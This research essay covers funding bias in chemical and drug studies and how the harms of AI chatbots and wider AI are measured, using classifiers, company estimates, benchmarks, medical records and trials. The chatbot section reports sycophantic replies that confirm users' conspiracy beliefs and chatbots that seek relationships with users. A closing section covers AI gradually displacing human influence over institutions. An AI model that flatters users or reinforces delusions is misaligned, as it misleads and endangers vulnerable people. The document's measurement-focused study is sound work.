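Sponsorship does not always push results the same way. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal experiments on these cholesterol-lowering drugs, and the independent ones reported larger benefits. Companies have good reason to be cautious at that stage, because a false success in animals leads to expensive failures in human trials. Academics may be keener to find an effect, since a striking result is easier to publish. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies drew conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 independent ones.

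There is less evidence about funding bias in research on industrial chemicals. In *Chemical Safety Studies*, Conrad and Becker (2011) accepted that the bias exists in drug trials but noted that nobody had studied it systematically across a wide range of substances in toxicology. Becker worked for the American Chemistry Council, a trade association. The two also argued that somebody always pays for research, and that governments and environmental groups can influence results too. A later paper, *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely*, reports that studies of chemicals, tobacco, nutrition and electromagnetic fields also tend to favour their sponsors.

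Studies of the same chemical often reach different results depending on who paid for them. Sass (2006), in *Credibility of Scientists*, cites EPA scientists who compared studies on whether the weedkiller atrazine causes mutations. All the studies that manufacturers had submitted were negative, unlike the published literature. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* describes a 2019 EPA evaluation of another weedkiller, paraquat, in which the industry's studies mostly found no link with Parkinson's disease.

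Manufacturers may have held back unfavourable studies, but journals also prefer positive findings, and either practice could produce the contrast for atrazine. Study design matters too. *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards*, a review of bisphenol A (a chemical used in plastics), argues that companies mostly follow the standard protocols that regulators require, while universities look for new mechanisms, often with few animals. Critics reply that the standard protocols are too old and insensitive to detect many effects. Both descriptions can be true, in which case the universities' small exploratory studies are more likely to produce false alarms and the companies' standard tests are more likely to miss real harms.

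### The CFC makers' research fund

CFC manufacturers paid for research that helped end the use of their product. In 1972, before Molina and Rowland made their prediction, DuPont invited other producers to fund joint research on what happened to the gases in the environment. The companies ran the programme through a panel of their trade association. From 1978 the panel helped pay for the first network of stations to measure CFCs in the air continuously, and in 1987 the association co-sponsored the Antarctic flights.

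The producers also gave their production figures to an accounting firm, which published the totals without revealing any one company's sales. Atmospheric scientists needed these totals to compare the amount of CFCs released by industry with the amount still in the air.

Even so, the companies formed a lobbying group in 1980 to oppose further limits. DuPont had made a promise like Kehoe's in 1975, saying in advertisements that it would stop making the compounds if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. In early March 1988, its chairman still told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after an international panel reported that ozone had fallen over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont announced that it would phase out production.

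DuPont's promise led to action in 13 years, while critics of lead spent decades trying to meet the condition in Kehoe's. This was partly because British and American government scientists had their own instruments, so no company could control whether ozone loss became known. DuPont could also expect to sell the replacements for CFCs. Industry money helped under these conditions, but the same companies might have behaved differently if they had owned all the data. Greater honesty among CFC makers doesn't fully explain the difference, since DuPont was withholding its findings on PFOA during much of this period.

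### Public laboratories since 2025

Public agencies provide most of the measurements that companies do not control, and several American agencies have recently faced proposals for large cuts. The administration's budget request for 2026 proposed closing NOAA's main research office, including the Global Monitoring Laboratory, whose scientists led the 2018 report of unexpected CFC-11 emissions. It also proposed cutting NASA's science budget by nearly half. Congress rejected most of these cuts in January 2026 and kept NASA's science funding close to its previous level.

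In July 2025 EPA announced that it would eliminate the Office of Research and Development, its main scientific arm, and move some of the work to a smaller office under the agency's head. It said its total staff had fallen from 16,155 in January to 12,448. EPA argued that the reorganisation would save money and bring its scientists closer to the agency's legal duties, while critics said it would leave them less independent.

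The research office ran the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which assesses whether a chemical can cause harm and how the harm changes with the dose, the first two steps in the Red Book. Chemical companies have long criticised IRIS as slow and too cautious, and in February 2025 Republicans in Congress introduced a bill to stop EPA from using IRIS assessments in regulation. With fewer scientists to do its own assessments, EPA would have to rely more on manufacturers' studies, as the Public Health Service did with lead after 1926.

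## What can be measured of chatbots' effects on their users

Researchers who study AI chatbots have an advantage over those who studied lead, PFAS and CFCs, because companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, keep transcripts of users' conversations. Anyone with access can count how often something happens across millions of conversations. It is much harder to find out what happened to the user afterwards, or what would have happened without the chatbot.

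*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 papers and lists 22 kinds of risk and harm, including suicide, psychosis, emotional dependence, false information and the sudden shutdown of a service a user depends on. All 22 come from 32 papers of argument and commentary that contain no new data. For most of the 22, the reviewers found it unclear how often the harm occurs or how badly it affects people.

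The other 87 papers do not fill the gap. Of 36 papers on dependence, 19 measured chatbot use and mental health only once, so they cannot show which came first. Six of the seven papers on psychosis were conceptual. The reviewers stopped searching in November 2025, did not grade the quality of the studies, and left out papers about benefits. They report finding no randomised trials, but elsewhere they discuss one with 981 participants.

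The table compares the main instruments available by late 2026 with the five requirements for measuring a diffuse harm.

| Instrument | Defined quantity | Sensitivity | Baseline | Sample and denominator | Link to injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on real chats | Yes | Can find rare chats, with uncertain error rates | No | Yes, in conversations | Weak |
| Company estimates of users in distress | Partly | Unknown | No | Yes, in weekly users | No |
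| Simulated conversations | Yes | Good for the cases tested | Usually an older model | No real users | No |
| Incident databases | Partly | Only cases that become public | No | No | Serious injury, disputed cause |
| Medical records | Partly | Only cases a clinician writes down | No | Patients, not chatbot users | Diagnosed illness, uncertain cause |
| Randomised trials | Yes | Small average effects, not rare ones | Yes, but usually another chatbot | Yes | Yes, for mood and loneliness |

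### Classifiers on real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. They looked for three ways in which a chatbot could lead people away from the facts or from their own values:

- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
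- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, for instance by asking it whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending a partner messages that the chatbot wrote word for word.

The researchers wanted to find these patterns without reading people's private chats, so they had AI models do the reading:

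1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each distortion. When it gave a moderate or severe rating, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened.
3. The larger model wrote short descriptions of the behaviour it had found.
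4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers to read.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Most often, the chatbot agreed too readily with something the user already believed. In some conversations it treated technical glitches and workplace encounters as proof of a conspiracy, with replies such as "CONFIRMED".

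A rate of 0.076% in 1.5 million conversations is about 1,140 conversations, enough to keep the random error to roughly 6%. Rating errors could matter much more. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings, but the scale has only four levels, and a moderate conversation rated severe would still meet that standard. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones, mistakenly rating a tenth of them severe would double the severe count. The first filter also missed about 10% of the conversations it should have kept.

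The overall rate also depends on what people use the chatbot for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion. The figure was under 1% for conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A chatbot that people used less for programming and more for personal advice would have a higher rate even if it gave the same replies to the same questions.

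For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues calculate that about 76,000 would involve severe potential for reality distortion. That would be about 28 million a year, but far fewer people could be having them. If each user has three conversations a day, the chatbot has about 33 million users. If the same people have the severe conversations every day, they number about 76,000, or 0.2% of users. If every conversation carries the same risk, more than half of users will have at least one severe conversation within a year. Researchers would have to follow users over time to choose between these estimates, but the study looked at single conversations.

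The study measured the potential for distortion because a transcript rarely reveals what the user values or does next. A user may ignore the chatbot, or may believe it and never mention the consequences. The study also found some signs of actual distortion, such as users acting on a conspiracy theory or expressing regret over a message in words like "it wasn't me". Actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. These figures include moderate cases, so dividing 0.048% by the 0.076% rate of severe cases does not give the share of severe cases that led to harm.

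Sharma and colleagues think these are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may not return to say so. But the classifier may have flagged some conversations wrongly, and some users may have arrived with a false belief that they would have acted on anyway. Showing that the chatbot caused users' actions would require a comparison with similar people who didn't use it, which the study did not have.

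User complaints would be a poor substitute for the classifier. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This also matters for how companies build chatbots, because they often use people's ratings in training. The share of flagged conversations in this set rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. That could mean the chatbot changed or different people had started leaving ratings.

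### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for people instead of conversations. It estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and the technology newsletter Platformer used that figure to calculate totals of 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Some people belong to more than one group.

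With conditions this rare, false alarms can make up a large part of the count. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the error rates are known, anyone can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the classifier detects 80% of the users who show signs of psychosis or mania. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, a flagged rate of 0.07% implies a true rate of about 0.075%. If it wrongly flags 6 in 10,000, the true rate is 0.0125%, one-sixth as high. Either classifier would be right about more than 99.9% of the users without signs. OpenAI did not publish the error rates with its estimates, so outsiders cannot calculate the true rate. Human checking is also limited, because the few people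 who review disturbing ChatGPT messages have more than they can handle, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

Even perfect counts would not show whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone, because they lack a baseline. Platformer points out that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year and that the wider crisis began before ChatGPT. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million users with suicidal plans is equally consistent with ChatGPT having raised the number by 10%, which would have added about 110,000 people, or lowered it by 10%, which would have spared about 130,000 others.

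A company could partly make up for the missing baseline by repeating the measurement and looking for a jump after it changed its model. But OpenAI warns that its later figures may not be comparable because its definitions and methods keep changing. Researchers were still citing the October 2025 estimates a year later. By then, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI had released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT.

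### Simulated conversations

Testers can also write messages that a distressed user might send and score the chatbot's replies. This kind of test, called a benchmark, lets them present the same rare situation to many models without putting anyone at risk. The review by Diel and colleagues included 29 studies of chatbots used for mental health support, and 18 of them worked this way. These 18 studies found that chatbots usually answered questions about suicide with adequate safety information, but sometimes misjudged how severe a case was or gave harmful replies.

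A benchmark measures a chatbot's behaviour, and the score depends heavily on the chosen cases and the judge. OpenAI evaluated its October 2025 update using an automated test, real conversations, and clinicians' ratings of replies. The table shows the fall in undesirable replies, with the first column calculated from the pass rates OpenAI published.

| Subject | Automated test | Real conversations | Clinicians' ratings |
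|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two methods used an earlier version of GPT-5 for comparison, which may explain some of the gap. OpenAI chose conversations for the automated test because they were likely to go wrong, so an 8% failure rate does not mean that 8% of real users in distress got a bad reply. All three methods found an improvement, but a reader who saw only the first column would think the problem was nearly solved.

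Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had picked between the two labels at random. An automated judge can apply one standard consistently, but that does not show which clinician was right when two disagree.

AI judges make it practical to compare more replies than a panel of people could easily read. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They had another model, GPT-4.1, score the 10,000 replies from 1 to 10 for how much the chatbot seemed to be seeking a relationship with the user. The average score rose by 0.95 points a year. If the judge model has biases, they will affect the scores.

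Most of these tests start a new chat with no history. A real user may have talked to the same chatbot for months, and replies can get worse over a long conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Each reply along the way could pass a single-message test. A test that uses only obvious delusions would also make a chatbot look safer than it is. In a simulation by Yeung and colleagues that Diel and colleagues describe, chatbots were more likely to reinforce delusions that the user only hinted at than ones the user stated openly.

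Some benchmarks have a human baseline. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots' personal advice with advice from ordinary people and found the chatbots more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter or agree. It also cites experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to act considerately towards others. Such experiments start to provide the missing evidence of how a bad reply changes the person who reads it.

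### Incident databases and medical records

Incident databases collect cases from news reports, lawsuits and complaints. They show that a harm can occur and often describe it in detail, which helps researchers decide what a classifier should look for. But they cannot show how common the harm is among users. If a database lists 50 cases one year and 100 the next, the risk per user may have doubled, twice as many people may have used chatbots, or journalists may have become more interested in such cases.

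Counting reported deaths doesn't show how a chatbot affects suicide overall, though a transcript may provide strong evidence about a single death. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users with a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, close to the world average. About 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Raising or lowering that rate by 1% would mean 720 more or fewer deaths a year. A database with 50 reported deaths is compatible with either change.

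Medical records at least cover a known number of patients. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for AI-related words in the notes of those diagnosed with psychosis, then read the matches. They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and to have triggered new ones in three who were previously healthy.

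For 17 of the 28 patients, this was their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among patients whose notes mentioned AI in other ways. People may be more vulnerable to a chatbot early in the illness. Clinicians may also ask more about a patient's recent life during a first episode, and so be more likely to hear about chatbots.

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's figures, which measure something different. The 0.013% is the share of Vanderbilt mental health patients, over more than three years, whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened. OpenAI's figures are the shares of users in one week (0.07%) and of messages (0.01%) with possible signs of psychosis or mania from any cause. The Vanderbilt sample may also include many patients who never used a chatbot and leave out many people whom a chatbot harmed but who never went to hospital.

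Researchers in Denmark screened records from nearly 54,000 patients and found cases in which chatbot use seemed to have harmed patients, mostly by worsening delusions, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026). Doctors there did not routinely ask about chatbots. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* quotes one of the researchers, Søren Østergaard, as saying the study saw only "the tip of the iceberg". A low count in such records may mean either that few people were harmed or that few doctors asked.

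Researchers could come closer to linking a conversation with an injury by joining chatbot transcripts with patients' medical records. The University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to do this for people with mental illness, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Researchers would still need comparable patients who had not used a chatbot, but they could check whether the troubling conversations came before the symptoms.

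### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets which chatbot, so any later difference between large enough groups probably comes from the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports a randomised trial with 981 adults, who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, each combining a way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

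By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But the researchers had not randomised how long people used it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents that supports this explanation. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

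A less obvious problem with the comparison between voice and text is that it adjusts for time spent, which the type of chatbot itself affected. After this adjustment, Fang and colleagues found that voice users were less dependent on the chatbot than text users and less lonely, though by only 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. These advantages faded with heavier use. But average use ranged from 4.4 minutes a day for text to 6.2 for the expressive voice, so six minutes a day was heavy use for a text user and ordinary for someone using the expressive voice. Comparing people who spent equal time therefore means comparing different kinds of people, which randomisation was supposed to prevent.

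Kirk and colleagues, some of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth more directly. They found a pattern of activity inside an open model, Llama 3.1, that made it act as if it wanted a relationship. They made five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern. They then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about emotional matters and others about politics.

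The warmer versions made people more attached. Compared with the colder ones, they raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 and the wish for future AI companionship by almost 6. They were also more engaging, but this advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. The effects on attachment were strongest for the moderately warm version, which was a little warmer than typical models released in 2025.

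The trial found no effect of warmth on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. Leaded petrol lowered average IQ by an estimated 2.6 points, or about 0.17 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have detected an effect of that relative size. The trial also found no clear effect on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

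These are fairly strong null results for four weeks of short conversations, but they compare warm chatbots with cold ones. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the same questions a month later, but the researchers did not randomise people between the two studies, so this group was not a true control. A third of the main participants had also used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. Like Needleman's comparison with low-lead children, who still had some lead in their bodies, the study measures the effect of more exposure rather than of any exposure.

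An average can also hide harm to a minority. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, which they treat as a possible sign of dependence. About 23% of participants fitted this description, but that figure means little by itself, because about a quarter would fit it by chance if both trends were random. The comparison between groups is better evidence. The warmer versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people, though a case here is a pattern in questionnaire answers, not a diagnosis.

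Neither trial could measure rare injuries. If a chatbot caused a psychotic episode in one user in 1,000 over four weeks, only about two of the 2,028 participants would have one. Researchers also watch participants closely and would withdraw anyone in danger, so a trial large enough to count such injuries would be unethical as well as expensive.

Trials can detect benefits, which counts of troubling conversations cannot. In the British trial, the warmer versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the colder ones did, but the gain faded over the month. Diel and colleagues cite early reviews in which chatbots showed promise for treating mental health problems. Those reviews mostly cover tools used under supervision, so their results may not apply to people who use a general-purpose chatbot alone.

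Some benefits are visible only with a control group. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial designed to test whether Flourish, a well-being app with an AI coach, raised American students' well-being or protected them from a decline. If students' well-being normally falls by 5 points during a term, but by only 2 among those who use the app, the app has helped by 3 points. A survey of its users alone would suggest that it had made them worse.

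## AI harms that still lack an adequate instrument

Dependence and delusion among chatbot users leave traces in transcripts, but other suspected harms of AI happen mostly outside chatbot conversations, for instance when a doctor works without AI software or an employer sorts job applications. The table lists five of these harms, along with job losses as a contrast, because governments already measure employment well.

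| Harm | Quantity one would want | Best proxy in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | How well people work without AI, compared with people who never used it | Growths that doctors find without AI; short unaided tests | A baseline and a sample, outside a few professions |
| Convergence of writing and ideas | How far AI has narrowed the range of what people write and think | Similarity between texts; concentration of citations | A baseline; a link to injury |
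| Shifts in public belief | Changes in what people believe because of AI | Opinion polls; experiments with single conversations | Sensitivity; a baseline |
| Small repeated disadvantages from ranking | Opportunities a person loses over many years | Selection rates within one system | A sample that follows people between systems; a link to injury |
| Loss of human influence over institutions | How far people can still change what an institution does | How much work AI does; whether a human signs off | An agreed quantity, and so everything else |
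| Job losses (contrast) | Jobs that would exist without AI | Layoffs that employers blame on AI; payroll comparisons | A baseline, and so attribution |

Computer scientists have proposed hundreds of ways to measure whether an AI system is ethical, but few would fill these gaps. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures from 257 papers. About 90% concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Most assess the model (57%) or its output (43%), and only a quarter assess how people interact with the output. Some measures count in more than one group.

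The reviewers classed 205 of the measures as signals of harm to society as a whole. All 205 concern either how well people can understand a system or how much energy it uses and carbon it emits. None addresses cultural, socio-economic or political harm. Only a few papers, all on energy and emissions, discussed how their measures could support long-term monitoring.

Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. For example, one measure counts how often a model completes a sentence with offensive words, but it does not show how the words affected anyone. Only 27% of the measures came with a criterion for interpreting the result, so most produce a number with no indication of what level is worrying.

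The review searched computing literature published up to August 2023. It therefore misses most research on modern chatbots, as well as work by doctors and economists, who have measured some of these harms more directly.

### Loss of skill

Doctors who look for bowel cancer measured their own performance before AI arrived. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, so this measure was already linked to injury.

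At the end of 2021, four Polish centres installed AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before installation and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

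The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that changed at the centres. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors would also find fewer adenomas. Osmani doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A comparison with doctors at similar centres that did not install AI would have helped, but the study had none.

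It is also unclear whether patients were worse off. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a change of nearly half.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in polyp detection after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Their data came from a national registry, which records whether a doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across. The doctors found one in 29.7% of colonoscopies before AI and 30.0% afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%. Chance could easily explain that difference,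 but the data are also compatible with a fall to about 23%.

Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. The registry also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, so doctors who had begun to miss only the smallest ones would have shown no decline.

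Neither study can show which doctors got worse. Of the six experienced Norwegian doctors, three had lower rates at the end and three had higher. If a doctor's true rate is 30% and each phase has 100 colonoscopies, chance alone can move the result by up to 13 points in either direction. Neither the doctor nor the hospital would be able to detect a 6-point fall in that doctor's rate.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of AI in diagnosis and concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on it does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. The evidence is this limited even in a field with a standard measure, a registry and a known link to cancer, all of which most occupations lack.

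Ordinary performance records would not reveal the loss, because they show what people achieve with AI. Suppose an auditor without AI finds 80 of every 100 errors in a set of accounts. After two years of using AI, she finds 92 with it but only 60 without it. Her firm's records show an improvement from 80 to 92. The firm will discover the decline only if it tests her without AI, or if the AI fails.

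*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the evidence of skill loss in software engineering consists of automatically collected industry data and people's own accounts. It also describes research on aviation, where automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to follow the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A test of manual flying would therefore have missed most of the loss.

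Confidence is a poor proxy for skill. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) questioned people in three waves, during which AI use for regular work rose from 19% to 65%. It treats falling confidence as a sign of eroding skills. But people may also lose confidence because they have learned how hard a task is, and an overconfident person may have lost more skill than they realise.

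Experiments give better evidence of cause. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomised experiments with 1,222 people who solved mathematics or reading problems. Those with AI did better at first, but when the researchers took it away after only 10 to 15 minutes, their performance dropped sharply and they gave up more readily. That is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so the drop probably reflects effort or habit, as Osmani suspected of the Polish doctors. The experiments do not show what happens after years of use.

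To find that out, researchers would have to test how well a representative sample of workers can do their jobs without AI, and repeat the test every year or two, much as the American health survey regularly tests people's blood. They would also need to follow a comparison group of similar people who rarely use AI, and some occupations may soon have few such people.

### Convergence of writing and ideas

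People who ask the same few chatbots for a first draft may write more alike, even if each draft is better than what its author would have written alone. Researchers can detect this only by comparing many texts.

Researchers can measure it by scoring how similar two texts are and averaging over many pairs. Suppose two ordinary texts have a similarity of 0.30 on average, and two texts written with AI have 0.50. If a mixed pair is no more alike than an ordinary one, the average over all pairs is:

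average similarity = 0.30 + 0.20 × p²

Here *p* is the share of texts written with AI. When *p* is 10%, the average is 0.302, and hardly anyone would notice the difference from 0.30, the average without AI. At 50% it is 0.35, and at 90% it is 0.46. The effect grows with the square of *p*, so an early study would find almost nothing and might wrongly reassure people.

Finding a baseline is harder. Text untouched by AI is becoming scarce, and people who never use a chatbot still read and imitate those who do, much as Kehoe's comparison groups had lead in their bodies too. Archives from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can provide a baseline, as did the old blood samples in which Kris Hansen found no PFOS. But writing would have changed between 2022 and 2026 even without AI. Researchers can partly allow for this by comparing the change since 2022 with changes over earlier four-year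 periods.

To compare recent texts written with and without AI, researchers need a way to tell them apart, and sorting errors make the difference look smaller than it is. Suppose texts written with AI cover fewer topics on average. If a fifth of the texts in each group belong in the other, the measured gap will be 60% of the true one.

Citations are another proxy. If scientists use the same AI tools to find papers, a few papers may receive a larger share of citations. Search engines can have the same effect, and so can rapid growth in the number of papers, which leaves scientists less able to read widely. A study of citations would have to separate these causes.

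Even a clear rise in similarity would not establish harm. Patients may benefit when a thousand hospital leaflets share the same plain style, although a thousand research proposals with the same idea would waste money. Rismani and colleagues describe a measure called commonality, which indicates whether a recommendation system's content gives users a shared cultural experience. The measure's designers count that as a benefit. To establish harm, researchers would have to show what people lose when texts converge, such as missed discoveries.

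### Shifts in public belief

A popular chatbot whose answers lean slightly one way could change public opinion without any user noticing. Opinion polls, the obvious instrument, are too coarse to detect a small shift. To detect a shift of 1 percentage point on an evenly divided question, with the usual 80% power, pollsters would need about 39,000 people in each of two polls, but many national polls question about 1,000. In a country with 250 million adults, a shift of that size means that 2.5 million people have changed their minds.

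Larger polls would show that opinion had moved but not whether chatbots had moved it, because news, prices and elections also change people's minds. Comparing chatbot users with non-users is unreliable, since the two groups differ in age, education and many other respects.

An average can also stay the same while individuals change. If people are split 50–50 on an issue, a chatbot that tends to agree with its users could make both sides more certain without changing the split. To detect this, pollsters would have to ask how strongly people hold their views and interview the same people repeatedly.

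Experiments can measure how much one conversation changes people's answers, because researchers can randomly decide what the chatbot argues. Estimating the effect on a whole country also requires knowing how many people have such conversations and how long the effect lasts. Suppose a conversation changes the minds of 2 people in 100, a tenth of adults have such a conversation, and half of the effect persists. National opinion would move by 0.1 percentage points, and checking that estimate would take two polls of about 3.9 million people each.

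Some of the measures Rismani and colleagues collected concern influence on users. One is how often people accept an AI system's suggestions, and another is how far the system changes the point at which they decide to act. Both apply to particular tasks, and neither measures what people believe after they stop using the system.

### Small disadvantages that add up

The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* contrasts two ways software can treat job applicants unfairly. It can reject someone outright, which people can observe, or it can consistently rank certain candidates a little lower, which is harder to see but may do as much damage over time. The essay offers no data on this, but a simple calculation shows how such a harm could escape current tests.

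A common rule of thumb is that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. Suppose a person must pass through five automated rankings to get a good job, from seeing the advertisement to getting the final interview, and members of one group pass each stage at 95% of the rate of everyone else. Each stage meets the 80% threshold, but the group's relative selection rate across all five is about 77% (0.95⁵), which is below it.

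An auditor would also need a lot of data to detect the disadvantage at a single stage. If a system selects 10% of one group and 9.5% of the other, the auditor would need about 55,000 applicants from each group to find the difference reliably. Few employers have that many, although a company that sells the same software to hundreds of employers might.

Tracking applicants across employers matters even when every group has the same selection rate. Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers judge people independently, about one applicant in 1,000 will be rejected by all ten. If they all use the same ranking, half will be. In both cases, each employer's records show a 50% rejection rate. To see the difference, researchers would have to link each person's applications across employers.

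They would also need a baseline from human recruiters, who discriminate too. Software that puts a group at a 5% disadvantage harms that group compared with fair treatment, but it may still discriminate less than the recruiters it replaced.

### Loss of human influence over institutions

Governments and companies respond to people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, voters and customers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that as AI replaces human work and thinking, this dependence could weaken gradually, without a sudden takeover. They propose tracking economic, cultural and political indicators, but acknowledge that there are no external reference points to compare them with.

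Researchers have since proposed more precise measures. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write in a RAND report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, that no widely accepted metrics exist for this loss of agency. Their proposal is based on decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power by losing any member. They would track the size and membership of minimal coalitions, and how decisive coalitions are distributed.

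In a committee of five people who decide by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of the ten is all human. If they take over three, the systems can decide everything by themselves, and the humans need at least one system's vote to decide anything. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides every question.

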